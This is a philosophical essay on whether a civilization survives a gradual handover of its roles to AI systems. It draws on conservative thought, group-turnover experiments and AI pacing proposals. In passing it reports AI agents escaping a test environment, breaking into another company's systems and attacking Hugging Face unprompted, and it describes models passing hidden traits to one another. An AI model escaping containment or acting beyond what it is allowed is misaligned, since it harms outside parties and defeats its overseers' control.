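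The maintenance test does not address the possibility that a civilization's human members are irreplaceable. Tollefsen (2016) distinguishes vital parts that can be replaced from parts for which no substitute is possible. An animal cannot live without a heart, for example, but it can live with a transplanted one. Human members might be like the heart, or they might have no possible substitute, in which case a civilization would end with its last human even if it had absorbed every AI system along the way.

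### The version that survives

A narrower analogy does hold. If AI systems became parts of our society and preserved whatever a civilization must keep, our civilization would not end just because they were made of silicon. The neuron argument lends this some support, and it gives critics a reason to look beyond the "metal and math" that Hanson asks about.

But both conditions concern societies, and no fact about brains can show that a real handover would meet them. Objecting only to what AI systems are made of is a weak argument. A stronger objection is that they will do our work differently, or end up maintaining themselves beside us. The brain case excludes these possibilities by assuming that the surgeons' chips are perfect.

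## Why the speed of social change might matter

In the neuron-replacement cases, each chip works perfectly as soon as surgeons install it. A society needs years to train a new judge and find out whether she is any good. Pace could therefore matter to a civilization even if it made no difference to a brain. It is hard to tell whether slowness itself protects a civilization or whether what people do with the extra time protects it.

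### Two societies with the same end

On what could be called the intrinsic view, speed matters in itself, so a slow handover continues a civilization better than a fast one even when the two are otherwise the same. On the effects view, speed matters only because of its effects, such as how much time people have to learn or object. On the indifference view, speed has no bearing on whether a civilization continues.

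To separate these views, imagine two copies of today's society that hand over to AI, one taking 20 years and the other 500. They end up identical, with the same AI systems in the same offices under the same laws. In both, the AI systems learn the same amount from the people they replace, and the same share of people consent after equally careful thought. The same languages, crafts and livelihoods disappear, with the same amount of suffering.

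On the effects view, the slow society has no advantage left. The intrinsic view is right only if some remaining difference favours the slow society. One remaining difference is that nobody alive at the end of its 500 years remembers the beginning, while in the fast society most people who were adults at the start are still there at the end, provided the handover did not kill them. If this matters at all, it seems to favour the fast society, because people at the end can still remember the beginning.

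The intrinsic view also has trouble explaining how speed should be measured. Suppose that everything in the fast society, including thought, growth and ageing, ran 25 times as fast as it does for us. Its 20 years would then contain as many lifetimes and elections as the other society's 500. It is hard to believe that one civilization could survive and the other end only because their changes took different numbers of calendar years. A defender might reply that speed matters relative to the length of a human life. But this reply must explain why a life is the right measure, and the obvious answers, that people need time to learn and to change their minds, concern the effects of speed rather than speed itself.

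None of this refutes someone who simply insists that a change completed within one lifetime is a rupture, but it leaves that person with few arguments to offer anyone who disagrees.

The indifference view suits people who think that only the end state matters. If a civilization ends with its last human member, for example, both societies eventually lose theirs. The slow one keeps it for an extra 480 years, which are well worth having but only delay the loss.

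### Oakeshott and Cohen on keeping what exists

Conservative philosophers seem the most likely to support the intrinsic view. The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott wrote in his 1956 essay *On Being Conservative* that "change is a threat to identity, and every change is an emblem of extinction" (reproduced in the 2013 blog post *The Great Eternal Now*). Oakeshott thinks the identity of a person or a community is only an unbroken series of accidents, each mattering in proportion to its familiarity. He thinks people defend their identity by keeping whatever is not under immediate threat and absorbing what is new without becoming unrecognizable to themselves.

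Oakeshott's example is the Maasai, who had to leave their old country for a reserve in Kenya. They gave the names of their old hills, plains and rivers to those of the new country. Oakeshott presents this as an abrupt change that a people survived. But a people could also lose all its place names one by one over five centuries. So on his account a community survives by absorbing change, and a slow pace only makes that easier.

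The example also fits a handover badly because the Maasai remained the same people in a new country, whereas a handover would replace the people and leave the country and its place names as they were. Oakeshott calls the renaming a "subterfuge" that avoids the *shame* of extinction. AI systems that sat in a building called the Supreme Court and wore the old robes would be using the same subterfuge, but nobody who had found the names familiar would be left.

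G. A. Cohen, in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), defends a bias towards keeping what has value, even when something of greater value could replace it. He says people can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to them, and not only for how much value it has. The bias is not absolute, according to a review of Cohen's book *Finding Oneself in the Other*. Still, someone who shares it has a reason to keep our courts even if AI courts would be somewhat better.

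Cohen's bias explains why losing our civilization would be bad, but it doesn't settle whether a slow handover would count as losing it. Cohen's conservative would object to a handover that destroyed the particular thing we value, whether it took 20 years or 500, and would have no objection to the speed of one that preserved it.

Attachment offers a more promising connection with speed. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that people become attached to the valuable things in their lives, and that severing these attachments hurts. Suppose that a handover closes 100 much-loved institutions at regular intervals. Someone who lives through all of a 20-year handover loses all 100, while someone who lives for 80 years of a 500-year handover loses only 16. But each closure hurts everyone alive at the time, so the slow handover spreads the same grief over more people.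 Five hundred years contain 6.25 such lifetimes, and 6.25 × 16 = 100. The slow handover reduces the total only if some people never form the attachment, as when children grow up without learning a dying language. That is a real benefit, but it is an effect of slowness, and the test case holds such effects equal.

Age can also add value. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) suggests that historical significance can explain many of Cohen's cases. A half-human, half-AI court that had sat for 300 years would have a history that a new court lacked. The slow society would therefore produce successors that were themselves worth conserving. It would still be unclear whether they continued our civilization, since a cathedral built on the site of a temple can become as old and as loved as the temple was without continuing it.

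### Judging one step before taking the next

The best-known arguments for gradual reform concern its effects. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), the Irish-born politician Edmund Burke attacked the French revolutionaries for trying to remake a whole society at once. He argued that legislators who proceed slowly can watch the effect of each step and use its success or failure to guide the next.

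The philosopher Karl Popper made a similar case in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) for what he called piecemeal social engineering, in which reformers tackle particular evils, compare the results with what they expected, and correct their mistakes. Planners who change everything at once cannot tell which measure caused which result. Popper did not think that piecemeal reforms had to be timid. He cared about whether people could find and undo an error, rather than about speed itself.

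Oakeshott's reasons for preferring a slow pace are of this kind. *Oakeshott On Conservatism, Cont'd* (Pollack, 2009) reproduces a passage in which he says that the total change is always more extensive than the change somebody designed. A person of conservative temperament therefore pauses to observe the consequences and make adjustments, and prefers changes that fix a specific defect to changes that aim at general improvement. A handover to AI that aimed to make everything work better would go against that preference for specific fixes, whatever its speed.

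How much a slow pace helps depends on how long the results of each step take to appear. Suppose a handover consists of 1,000 steps, and one of the first is to let AI systems teach young children. Nobody will know what kind of adults this produces for about 20 years. If the handover takes 20 years, all 1,000 steps will be finished before anyone knows. If it takes 500 years, at two steps a year, society will have taken only 40 when the first pupils grow up. It could still stop, and most of its teachers might still be human. But if the results of each step appeared within a week, society could be nearly as well informed during the fast handover as during the slow one.

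People also need time to adapt. A 50-year-old radiologist may not be able to change professions, but her daughter can choose a different one from the start. People need time to object, too. With a national election every five years, voters get four chances to reject a 20-year handover and 100 to reject a 500-year one.

A slow handover makes each step easier to undo but the whole process harder to reverse. If careers last 40 years and workers are spread evenly across them, half of the people who were working at the start of a 20-year handover would still be of working age at the end. They could go back to running the courts and hospitals. After a 500-year handover, nobody could, unless humans had still been trained for work they no longer did.

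### The 2026 proposals to pace AI

Leading AI developers have recently asked for more time in much the same terms. By one count in July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories want "the option to buy time" for security measures and oversight, and say competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they are asking for the ability to slow development, not for a stop or a pause. One signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but prefers a planned approach to a panicked one.

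In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for companies to improve their models more slowly. He was worried that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments seek a global agreement.

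Amodei clearly holds an effects view of speed, since he values extra time only when there is something to do with it. He says slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available then. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to make models safer. He also wants more time for public deliberation.

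Some action has followed. In November, Amodei proposed five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and repeated that a complete stop would be neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay is at least six weeks, until January 2027, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Six researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, have worked at Anthropic with employee-like access since mid-October.

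Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. This closely follows Burke's reasoning, since people can examine one step before it shapes the next. But Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, relays Reuters's observation that 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Punto Informatico adds that Anthropic and its competitors kept announcing more powerful models after September. In its view, a law has better prospects in the new Congress, which will have a Democratic majority, although President Trump could veto it.

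These measures control how fast companies develop AI, which is different from how fast a society hands its work over to AI. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports a related distinction from Elon Musk, who said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. Hospitals and ministries might adopt AI slowly while the models improve quickly, or keep replacing people for decades after the models stop improving.

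The timescales also differ. Two weeks may be enough to discover that a model cheats on its tests, but not how growing up with AI teachers affects children. Even six weeks is only about 0.6% of a 20-year upbringing. Amodei is mainly concerned with losing control of AI systems in the next few years, so this is not a criticism of him, but a gradualist cannot cite the pacing proposals as evidence that a handover would be slow.

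### How much of a population is new

Weber's model, L = 1 − rT, allows a rough comparison between the pace of a handover and the pace of ordinary generational turnover. L is the share of a population that has been incorporated, r is the share replaced each year, and T is the number of years incorporation takes.

For a human population, births of about 1.6% a year supply the new members. If upbringing takes 20 years, then

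L = 1 − (0.016 × 20) = 0.68

About 68% of the population have finished growing up, and the other 32% are still learning how their society works. The table shows what happens when the numbers change.

| Case | New members per year | Years to incorporate | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human births today | 1.6% | 20 | 0.68 |
| Births twice as frequent | 3.2% | 20 | 0.36 |
| Upbringing half as long | 1.6% | 10 | 0.84 |
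| Complete turnover in 500 years | 0.2% | 20 | 0.96 |
| Complete turnover in 20 years | 5% | 20 | 0 |
| Complete turnover in 20 years, quick incorporation | 5% | 1 | 0.95 |

A 20-year handover looks disastrous if AI systems take as long as children to be incorporated into society, but better than ordinary human turnover if they take only a year. The fast society in the test case would match the slow one if its AI systems took 0.8 years to be incorporated instead of 20, because 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.002 × 20. This is what we would expect on the effects view.

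In a real handover, children would still be born while AI systems arrived. If AI systems replaced a further 1% of the population each year and each took five years to incorporate, L would fall only slightly in the early decades, to 1 − (0.32 + 0.05) = 0.63. But AI systems would also replace one another. If companies retired every model after two years and each new one took a year to incorporate, L would be only 0.5 in an all-AI society, however long the handover from humans had taken.

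The hard part is deciding what T is for an AI system. Before its first day of work, a language model has read more of our culture than any person has, which suggests that T is very small. But reading about a society is different from having worked in it with colleagues who have adjusted to you. A newly qualified doctor, for example, has read a great deal but still lacks that experience.

The formula also simplifies by treating everyone as entirely new until their 20th birthday and fully incorporated from then on, and by giving a baby as much influence as a prime minister. It doesn't specify whether 1,000 copies of one AI model count as one new member or 1,000, and it doesn't measure what the members value.

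It also sets no minimum for survival, though human populations offer some evidence. In Niger more than half the population is under 20, which puts L below 0.5, and nobody thinks this is causing Nigerien society to fail to persist. High birth rates also count against adding a minimum by assuming that newcomers take proportionally longer to incorporate when established members are scarce. Under that assumption, if upbringing takes 20 years at L = 0.68, it would take 13.6 years in a society made up almost entirely of established members. A steady L would have to satisfy L(1 − L) = 13.6r, which is impossible once births exceed about 1.8% a year. Several countries have had birth rates well above 3% for decades, and their children do not take longer and longer to grow up. Whether a shortage of humans would slow the incorporation of AI systems is unknown.

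### Slow change that nobody notices

Burke and Popper assume that people are watching. If people aren't, slow change may be more dangerous than fast change, because sudden change at least attracts attention.

In *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) warns about a series of changes that each look fairly trivial, such as AI systems that write students' essays or keep lonely people company. Some people protest at first, but many then get used to the new arrangement, and Torres thinks that turning back becomes harder the further society goes. Torres calls this the "slow creep of AI normalcy" and expects it to end with humanity losing its power and eventually disappearing. The essay is an opinion piece, and its examples show that people use AI a great deal but not that they have stopped judging it. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it would defeat the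 main argument for going slowly, because even five hundred years of opportunities to object would help little if every generation regarded the arrangements it grew up with as normal.

The events of 2026 give some support to the other half of the argument, that sudden events provoke a response. The July statement appeared about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems, as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Amodei names the same incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, although it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. The timing does not prove that the incident prompted the statement, which is about automated research and does not mention the incident. People can also resist a sudden change only if it leaves them able to, and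 an overnight handover might be impossible to undo, however shocking it was.

Delay also harms people. A commenter on Pollack's post objects that conservatives resisted ending slavery and giving women the vote, and people who suffer an injustice don't benefit from ending it slowly. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI could bring such cures sooner, more people would die during a slower handover, and a comparison of fast and slow change should count those deaths too.

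The average speed of a handover is therefore a poor guide to how safe it is. Two societies could each take 500 years to complete one. In the first, two small changes a year pass without debate. In the second, one large, obvious change happens every 25 years, and no more are made until people who remember the old arrangement have compared it with the new one and voted on whether to go back. Only the second society uses the time the way Burke and Popper had in mind.

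## How overlapping generations pass on a culture

A society can compare a new arrangement with the old one only while somebody remembers the old one. Human societies always have such people because their generations overlap. In his essay *Of the Original Contract*, Hume imagined one generation replacing another all at once, as happens with silkworms and butterflies. If the new generation had enough sense to choose a government, it could agree on any constitution it liked and ignore its ancestors' laws. But among humans, people die and are born every hour. Hume concluded that government can be stable only if newcomers conform to the established constitution and closely follow their fathers' path.

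Hume was attacking the theory that governments owe their authority to the people's consent, so he needed to explain why each generation does not choose its government afresh. His explanation, that generations overlap, concerns political stability, and he does not claim that overlap makes the later society the same one. A gradualist can still use it to argue that the first AI systems to join a society would, like children, be outnumbered by established members and have to fit in with their laws. This argument weakens as the handover proceeds, because the AI systems would eventually be the majority. Human children also come to outnumber their elders, but only after growing up under the old constitution.

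### Mannheim on continuous change

The sociologist Karl Mannheim (1927), in *The Problem of Generations*, retold Hume's story and added his own thought experiment about a society in which one generation lives forever. In our society, new people keep arriving and old ones keep disappearing. Each person experiences only a short stretch of history, so people have to keep passing their culture on.

Mannheim thought that the turnover of generations changes a culture as well as preserving it. Newcomers meet the accumulated heritage for the first time, which he called "fresh contact", and they approach it differently from people who have grown old with it. They lose some of it, but they can also drop what is no longer useful. A society whose members never died would keep its habits more easily, but it would have to learn to forget the ones that were no longer useful.

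He also held that most of what one generation passes to the next is not deliberately taught. Children absorb attitudes that still work, and neither they nor their teachers notice. People begin to question these attitudes only at about 17. Conscious teaching mainly covers whatever has become problematic.

According to Mannheim, continuous turnover makes it easier to pass on a culture because the oldest do not have to deal with the youngest directly. People of intermediate ages, who are closer to both, make the first contact. Pupils also educate their teachers, and the older generation becomes more receptive to the young when society is changing quickly.

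It is hard to say where one human generation ends because people "are not produced in batches, as are pancakes", as Riesman puts it in *Found Generation*. AI models do come in batches, since a company runs many copies of the same model and, when a new version is ready, can switch every copy in every hospital on the same day. AI systems could therefore overlap with humans for centuries while each generation of AI, like a generation of silkworms, has almost no overlap with the next.

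### Replacing a group one member at a time

Psychologists have tested what survives turnover by replacing the members of small groups. R. C. Jacobs and Donald Campbell ran the first well-known experiment of this kind in 1961. They used an illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. Left to themselves, people put the movement at about 4 inches. Jacobs and Campbell formed groups of two to four people and included up to three collaborators, who posed as ordinary participants and claimed to see the light move 15 or 16 inches. They then replaced the collaborators one by one with new participants, and kept replacing members after the last collaborator had left.

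Newcomers went along with the exaggeration, and it outlasted the collaborators by several generations. But it shrank towards the ordinary estimate in every version of the experiment. Jacobs and Campbell had thought the strongest versions might produce a tradition that did not shrink. They put the decline down partly to the newcomers, who each gave slightly lower estimates than the people they learned from.

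In *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, MacNeil and Sherif suspected that the tradition had failed because it was so implausible. People's ordinary estimates vary over about 7 inches, whereas the collaborators had stayed within a single inch. MacNeil and Sherif therefore had their own collaborators spread their answers over a wider range, from 9 to 15 inches in some groups and from 15 to 21 inches in others. Each group of four started with three collaborators. One was replaced after each round of 30 estimates per member, so all three had gone after three rounds. Groups that never included a collaborator mostly averaged 4 to 6 inches.

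| Generation after the last collaborator left | Taught 9–15 inches: estimates still in range | Average estimate | Taught 15–21 inches: estimates still in range | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 91% | 11.2 inches | 63% | 15.9 inches |
| 2nd | 83% | 10.6 inches | 28% | 13.1 inches |
| 4th | 72% | 9.9 inches | 5% | 8.2 inches |
| 6th | 37% | 8.2 inches | 1% | 7.0 inches |
| 8th | 27% | 7.3 inches | 2% | 6.5 inches |

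If the longest-serving member left each time, nobody in the fourth generation had ever met a collaborator. Even so, 72% of the estimates followed the milder tradition, while the more extreme one had almost vanished. Both groups had the same overlap and pace of turnover, so neither factor can explain the difference.

The figures are rough because MacNeil and Sherif ran only two groups under each condition. The participants were also high-school students who had no stake in how far a light moved. MacNeil and Sherif point out that political and religious attitudes can last for generations even when they no longer suit the circumstances.

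In a 1971 experiment, Weick and Gilfillan replaced the members of three-person groups over 11 generations. The members had to choose numbers that added up to a target, and they could not talk to each other. Groups that started with a complicated procedure had switched to an easier one by the fourth generation. Groups that started with an easy procedure kept it throughout, although other procedures would have been just as easy.

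### Traditions that pay

In the dark room, the newcomers' own inclinations gradually weakened the tradition. In other experiments, traditions have grown stronger or better because newcomers could see that they worked. In *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties including traditions of rule giving*, Baum, Richerson and colleagues rotated 278 students through groups of four that chose between red and blue anagrams. Solving a red one earned each member 10 cents, while a blue one earned each member 25 cents but made the group wait before continuing. Every 12 minutes a new student replaced the longest-serving member, for 10 to 15 generations.

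An anagram took about a minute, so red paid 10 cents a minute. Blue paid 25 cents per anagram but added a wait, so it paid 12.5 cents a minute with a one-minute wait, 8.3 with two minutes and 6.3 with three. With the three-minute wait, all six groups strongly preferred red by the fourth generation. With the two-minute wait, most groups preferred red, but two later shifted towards blue. With the one-minute wait, the groups leaned only slightly towards blue and their preferences kept changing.

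Members also explained the choice to newcomers. Observers classified these explanations as accurate or mythical, and counted instructions given without a reason separately. A group can pass on a good choice with a false explanation of why it is good.

Caldwell and Millen's *Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory* discusses experiments in which learning built up over successive generations without trained demonstrators. In their 2008 studies, people joined and left a group in turn while making paper aeroplanes that had to fly far, or towers of spaghetti and modelling clay that had to be tall. Later participants made better planes and towers than earlier ones, and designs were more alike within a chain of participants than between chains.

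In a harder version of the tower task, the experimenters tested each tower's stability and waited five minutes before measuring it, so builders could not easily tell whether a new idea would work. These builders kept more closely to their own chain's designs than those in the easier version, and their towers barely improved. People seem to copy more when they cannot check for themselves. An AI system that could work out a better procedure on its own would have less reason to copy ours.

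*Population Turnover Facilitates Cultural Selection for Efficiency in Birds* (Chimento et al., 2021) compared groups that had turnover with groups that did not, which none of the studies above did. The researchers kept 18 captive populations of great tits in which an inefficient way of getting food had become established. They gradually replaced the residents of some populations with inexperienced birds and left the others unchanged. A more efficient method was much more likely to take over in the populations with turnover. Newcomers tried the efficient method more often than its popularity among the residents would suggest, though they did not invent more methods than residents did.

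This experiment resembles the handover that gradualists describe, with small steps and plenty of overlap, and turnover helped end the established tradition. The birds were better off by their own standards because they got food faster. It is less clear whose standards would apply if an AI newcomer dropped a human custom as inefficient. For example, a right of appeal slows a court down, but people may want to keep it anyway.

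### A model of turnover

A simple model separates the effect of one-by-one replacement from the effects of contact and accurate copying. Suppose that three members each hold a norm at strength 1, and that every newcomer adopts 0.8 of the average strength of the other two. Strength 0 means doing whatever newcomers would have done without any teaching, such as saying that the light moved 4 inches. If the original members leave one at a time, the three newcomers hold the norm at these strengths:

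0.8 × (1 + 1)/2 = 0.80

0.8 × (1 + 0.80)/2 = 0.72

0.8 × (0.80 + 0.72)/2 ≈ 0.61

Their average is 0.71. Suppose instead that the three original members teach all three newcomers at once and then leave together. Each newcomer learns from people who hold the norm at full strength, so the new group's average is 0.80. If the newcomers never meet the original members and find no record of them, they keep none of the norm.

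| How the members are replaced | Strength after one complete turnover | After two |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| All at once, after teaching | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| All at once, with no contact or record | 0 | 0 |

One-by-one replacement does worse than teaching everyone at once because later newcomers learn partly from people who are already imperfect copies. Overlap doesn't help if newcomers copy nothing. If we change 0.8 to 0, one-by-one replacement also ends at 0, even though old and new members lived together throughout.

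In practice, though, gradual replacement might improve the copying. Two established members can give one newcomer more attention than three can give three newcomers at once. Newcomers arriving one by one would need to adopt about 0.87 of what they saw, instead of 0.8, to end up with an average of 0.80, which is a small improvement. Mannheim's intermediate generations could help in the same way.

The model measures only what newcomers have learned. A group whose teachers had all left could abandon the norm the next day without anyone objecting, but a single newcomer among established members would find that harder. Hume made this point about constitutions. Gradual turnover may discourage newcomers from rejecting a norm even when it does not help them learn it.

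A written record changes the result more than the pace of replacement does. If every new group could learn from the original record as well as from living teachers, it would keep 0.80 however many groups had come before it, because errors would no longer build up. Now suppose that new groups learn partly from the record, with weight *w*, and partly from their predecessors, who hold the norm at strength *x*. The next group's strength is then

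x′ = 0.8 × [w + (1 − w)x]

With *w* = 0.5, the norm weakens from 1 to 0.80, 0.72 and 0.69, and settles at about 0.67. Without the record, it would fall towards 0. Hume's silkworm people could therefore inherit a good deal of their predecessors' culture if they had a library and chose to read the books in it.

### What AI systems take from text

AI systems can use a record unusually easily, because developers can train each new model on the same human texts as the last. Research on model training is consistent with the calculation. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues found that when each model learns from its predecessor's output, rare content disappears first. In a culture, that might be minority languages and unusual opinions. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models could avoid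 this collapse if developers kept the original data and added the new text to it.

A culture contains more than its texts. Mannheim remarks that the knowledge in libraries has an effect only when people keep using it. And much of what children absorb is never written down, because everyone who could write it down already knows it.

Text can pass on habits that nobody meant to teach. Some evidence comes from experiments that resemble the game of telephone, in which each person reads a text and writes down what they remember for the next person. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) traces the method to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. In 1932 Bartlett reported that Native American folk tales became shorter as English participants passed them along, dropping supernatural events or replacing them with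 familiar ones. Later studies found that information about social interactions survived better than other information, and that stories drifted towards gender stereotypes.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield ran similar tests on a version of ChatGPT in *Large Language Models Show Human-Like Content Biases in Transmission Chain Experiments* (2023). When the system summarized stories, it tended to keep the same kinds of content people do, including gossip-like social information and details that fit gender stereotypes. It had evidently picked up these biases from human writing.

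This supports the gradualist's case. When the traditions in the dark room faded, the estimates drifted towards what newcomers would have said without any teaching. Because those newcomers were people, the groups lost a custom but returned to something equally human. AI newcomers might drift towards something quite different. If their inclinations come largely from human writing, the difference may be smaller than their "metal and math" would suggest. But a shared taste for gossip is weak evidence about whether AI systems would keep juries or care for the old.

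### Feedback and shared work

Developers also train models on people's judgments of the models' answers. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) describes how about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's attempts, a small number of teachers for a system that millions of people may use. A child learns manners from relatives, neighbours and other children, who disagree with one another and see how the child behaves outside lessons, while someone who ranks written answers can correct only what appears in them.

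Working alongside people could fill some of the gaps. When a supervisor corrects a trainee lawyer, the trainee has usually changed by the next day, and the supervisor has learned something about her. A deployed language model can follow a correction during a conversation and may keep notes for later ones, but its parameters usually don't change. The next version learns from the correction only if the developer adds it to the training data. An AI system may therefore learn much less from years of shared work than a person would, which would slow the mutual adjustment that incorporation requires.

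### What people learn from AI systems

In Mannheim's account, pupils also educate their teachers, and there is some evidence that AI systems do the same. In *Hybrid Social Learning in Human-Algorithm Cultural Transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022), people solved planning problems in a chain, each learning from the player before. Some chains included an algorithm that did not share a typical human bias. The people immediately after it did better than they otherwise would have, but the improvement soon disappeared further down the chain as people drifted back to what came naturally to them, just as they had in the dark room.

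A later study by Brinkmann and colleagues, *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations* (2025), found that a machine's strategy could last among people only if they would not easily have found it themselves, were able to learn it, and gained a clear advantage from it. The same may be true in the other direction. AI systems would then tend to keep the human practices that help them do what they were trained to do. The practices most at risk would be those whose only advantage is that humans are fond of them.

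People may pick up habits from AI even when those habits give them no advantage. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura et al., 2024) analysed recorded talks and found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common in speech after its release. A few words matter little, and some speakers may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT had helped to write. But if people become more like AI systems while AI systems learn from people, agreement between the two becomes a poor measure of how much of the culture has survived. Suppose that the strength of an old norm among humans falls from 1 to 0.6 over a century, and their AI colleagues copy them perfectly. The two groups would agree completely even though the norm had lost two-fifths of its strength.

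### What AI systems pass to one another

Once most members of a society were AI systems, they would learn mainly from one another. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied how groups of language models settle on a convention. They repeatedly paired copies of a model and asked each to choose a name from a list. Both copies gained points if their choices matched and lost points otherwise. Each copy remembered only its recent rounds and knew nothing about the rest of the group, but the whole group came to use a single name.

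Some names became the group's convention much more often than others, even when a copy tested alone showed no preference between them. A committed minority could also overturn an established convention if it was large enough. The choice of a name was arbitrary, no humans took part, and AI systems in actual use would have more to guide them. Still, a group of AI systems could evidently have a collective bias that nobody would find by testing them separately. A ministry that carefully vetted each new system might therefore not know what customs the systems would develop together.

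AI systems may also inherit traits from each other that people cannot see. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although the numbers contained no references to animals. This generally happened only when both models started from the same base model. Mannheim describes a similar unnoticed transmission between parents and children, but humans can neither pass on nor receive traits in the way these models do. If AI systems pass their own traits to each other more accurately than they learn ours, the human part of the inheritance will weaken faster than the rest.

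Their generations are also short. Mannheim reports a suggestion by Auguste Comte, the nineteenth-century French philosopher, that halving the human lifespan would speed up progress because the old would hold it back for less time. If companies replaced their models every two years, a century would contain 50 generations of AI systems but only four human generations of 25 years. Suppose that each AI generation kept 99% of a norm and each human generation only 90%:

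AI systems: 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

Humans: 0.90⁴ ≈ 0.66

The AI systems would lose slightly more in the end, although each of them copied far more accurately. Returning to the original human record would prevent the losses from building up, but someone would have to decide that the record still mattered. Developers make that decision while humans are in control, but late in a handover the AI systems would make it.

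Hanson's claim that AI systems are our cultural descendants therefore leaves open how much of the culture they would keep. Researchers could measure this on a small scale by adapting the turnover experiments. They could start with four people who share a custom, replace them one at a time with AI systems, and then keep replacing those systems with newer models. The first AI system would probably adopt the custom, because three people would still be there to demonstrate it. It would be more important to measure how much of the custom remained several replacements later, when no member of the group had ever worked with a human.

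## Replacing a society's members and transferring its roles

A member is an individual who belongs to a society, whatever he or she does in it, while a role is a function, such as judge or engineer, that different holders can fill. A society can replace all its members and still have humans in its roles, or keep every member and give the roles to machines. If a ministry gives its work to AI systems, its former staff may lose their salaries, but they remain members of society as citizens, neighbours and parents. An experimenter who replaced four people with AI systems, by contrast, would remove those people from the group.

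### How a court outlives its judges

Philosophers disagree about what keeps a social group the same over time. *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change* (Lasagni 2022) contrasts two answers. One is that a group lasts only as long as its membership stays the same. The other, structuralism, is that a group lasts as long as its members, whoever they are, remain organized in the right way. When an editor of a philosophy journal retires and someone else joins the board, the first answer implies that there is now a different board. Structuralists say it is the same board, as most people would.

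The philosopher Gabriel Uzquiano made a similar point about the US Supreme Court. The Court continued to exist when Amy Coney Barrett succeeded Ruth Bader Ginsburg in 2020. Replacing one member of a set produces a different set, so the Court cannot be the set of its justices. Uzquiano also imagined that all nine justices, and nobody else, sat on a committee on judicial ethics. The Court and the committee would have the same members but be different bodies. He concluded that the Court is a group, which has members at any given time but is not identical with them.

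*The Chief Supreme Court Justice* objects that parallel reasoning would create a puzzle about a single office. The Chief Justice was William Rehnquist in 2004 and John Roberts in 2006, but nobody thinks there is a further thing that once consisted of Rehnquist and now consists of Roberts. "The Chief Justice" refers to different men at different times, and perhaps "the Supreme Court" likewise refers to different sets of people. Pagano (2023) reports that most philosophers treat a group as one thing, but places Uzquiano's later work within a minority view that a group just is its many members.

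The objection matters for a handover because a title can pass from one holder to the next without anything else persisting. If "our civilization" works like "the Chief Justice", AI successors could inherit only the phrase. A gradualist needs a group that itself persists, which structuralism offers.

Lasagni develops the philosopher Katherine Ritchie's version. In her account, an organized group is a structure that particular individuals have realized. The structure consists of positions, or nodes, and the relations between them. In a baseball team, for example, what the pitcher does depends on how that position relates to the catcher's and the others. The members are whoever occupies the nodes, and many sets of people could realize the same structure.

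This seems to support gradualists, since an AI system might occupy a node as well as a person could. But a structure can restrict who or what may occupy its nodes. Lasagni's example is the band Florence and the Machine, which has changed its musicians several times. If the singer Florence Welch left, fans would reasonably say it was no longer the same band, because only she can occupy one of its nodes.

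Other restrictions limit what kind of occupant a role can have. The US Constitution requires senators to be at least 30 years old and to have been citizens for nine years. It sets no qualifications for Supreme Court justices, but its framers presumably never considered nonhuman ones. Gradualists and their critics disagree about whether being human is an unwritten requirement for being a judge or a citizen, and Ritchie's account does not settle the question.

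Lasagni adds that a group can survive changes to its structure, within limits that depend on the social facts underlying it. Italians voted in 2020 to cut their parliament from 945 elected members to 600, and their constitution allows such amendments. Lasagni leaves open what happens when the underlying facts change. A handover could raise this problem, because if AI systems came to write the rules about who may hold office, they could lawfully abolish any requirement that officeholders be human.

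### Four combinations

The distinction between members and roles gives four possible cases.

| | Humans hold the roles | AI systems hold the roles |
|---|---|---|
| Members replaced | Ordinary generations: everyone alive in 1900 has died, and other humans do their work | Full succession: the people who began the handover have died, and AI systems do their work |
| Members kept | An uneventful week: the same people do the same jobs | Handover to AI: the same people are alive, but AI systems do their work |

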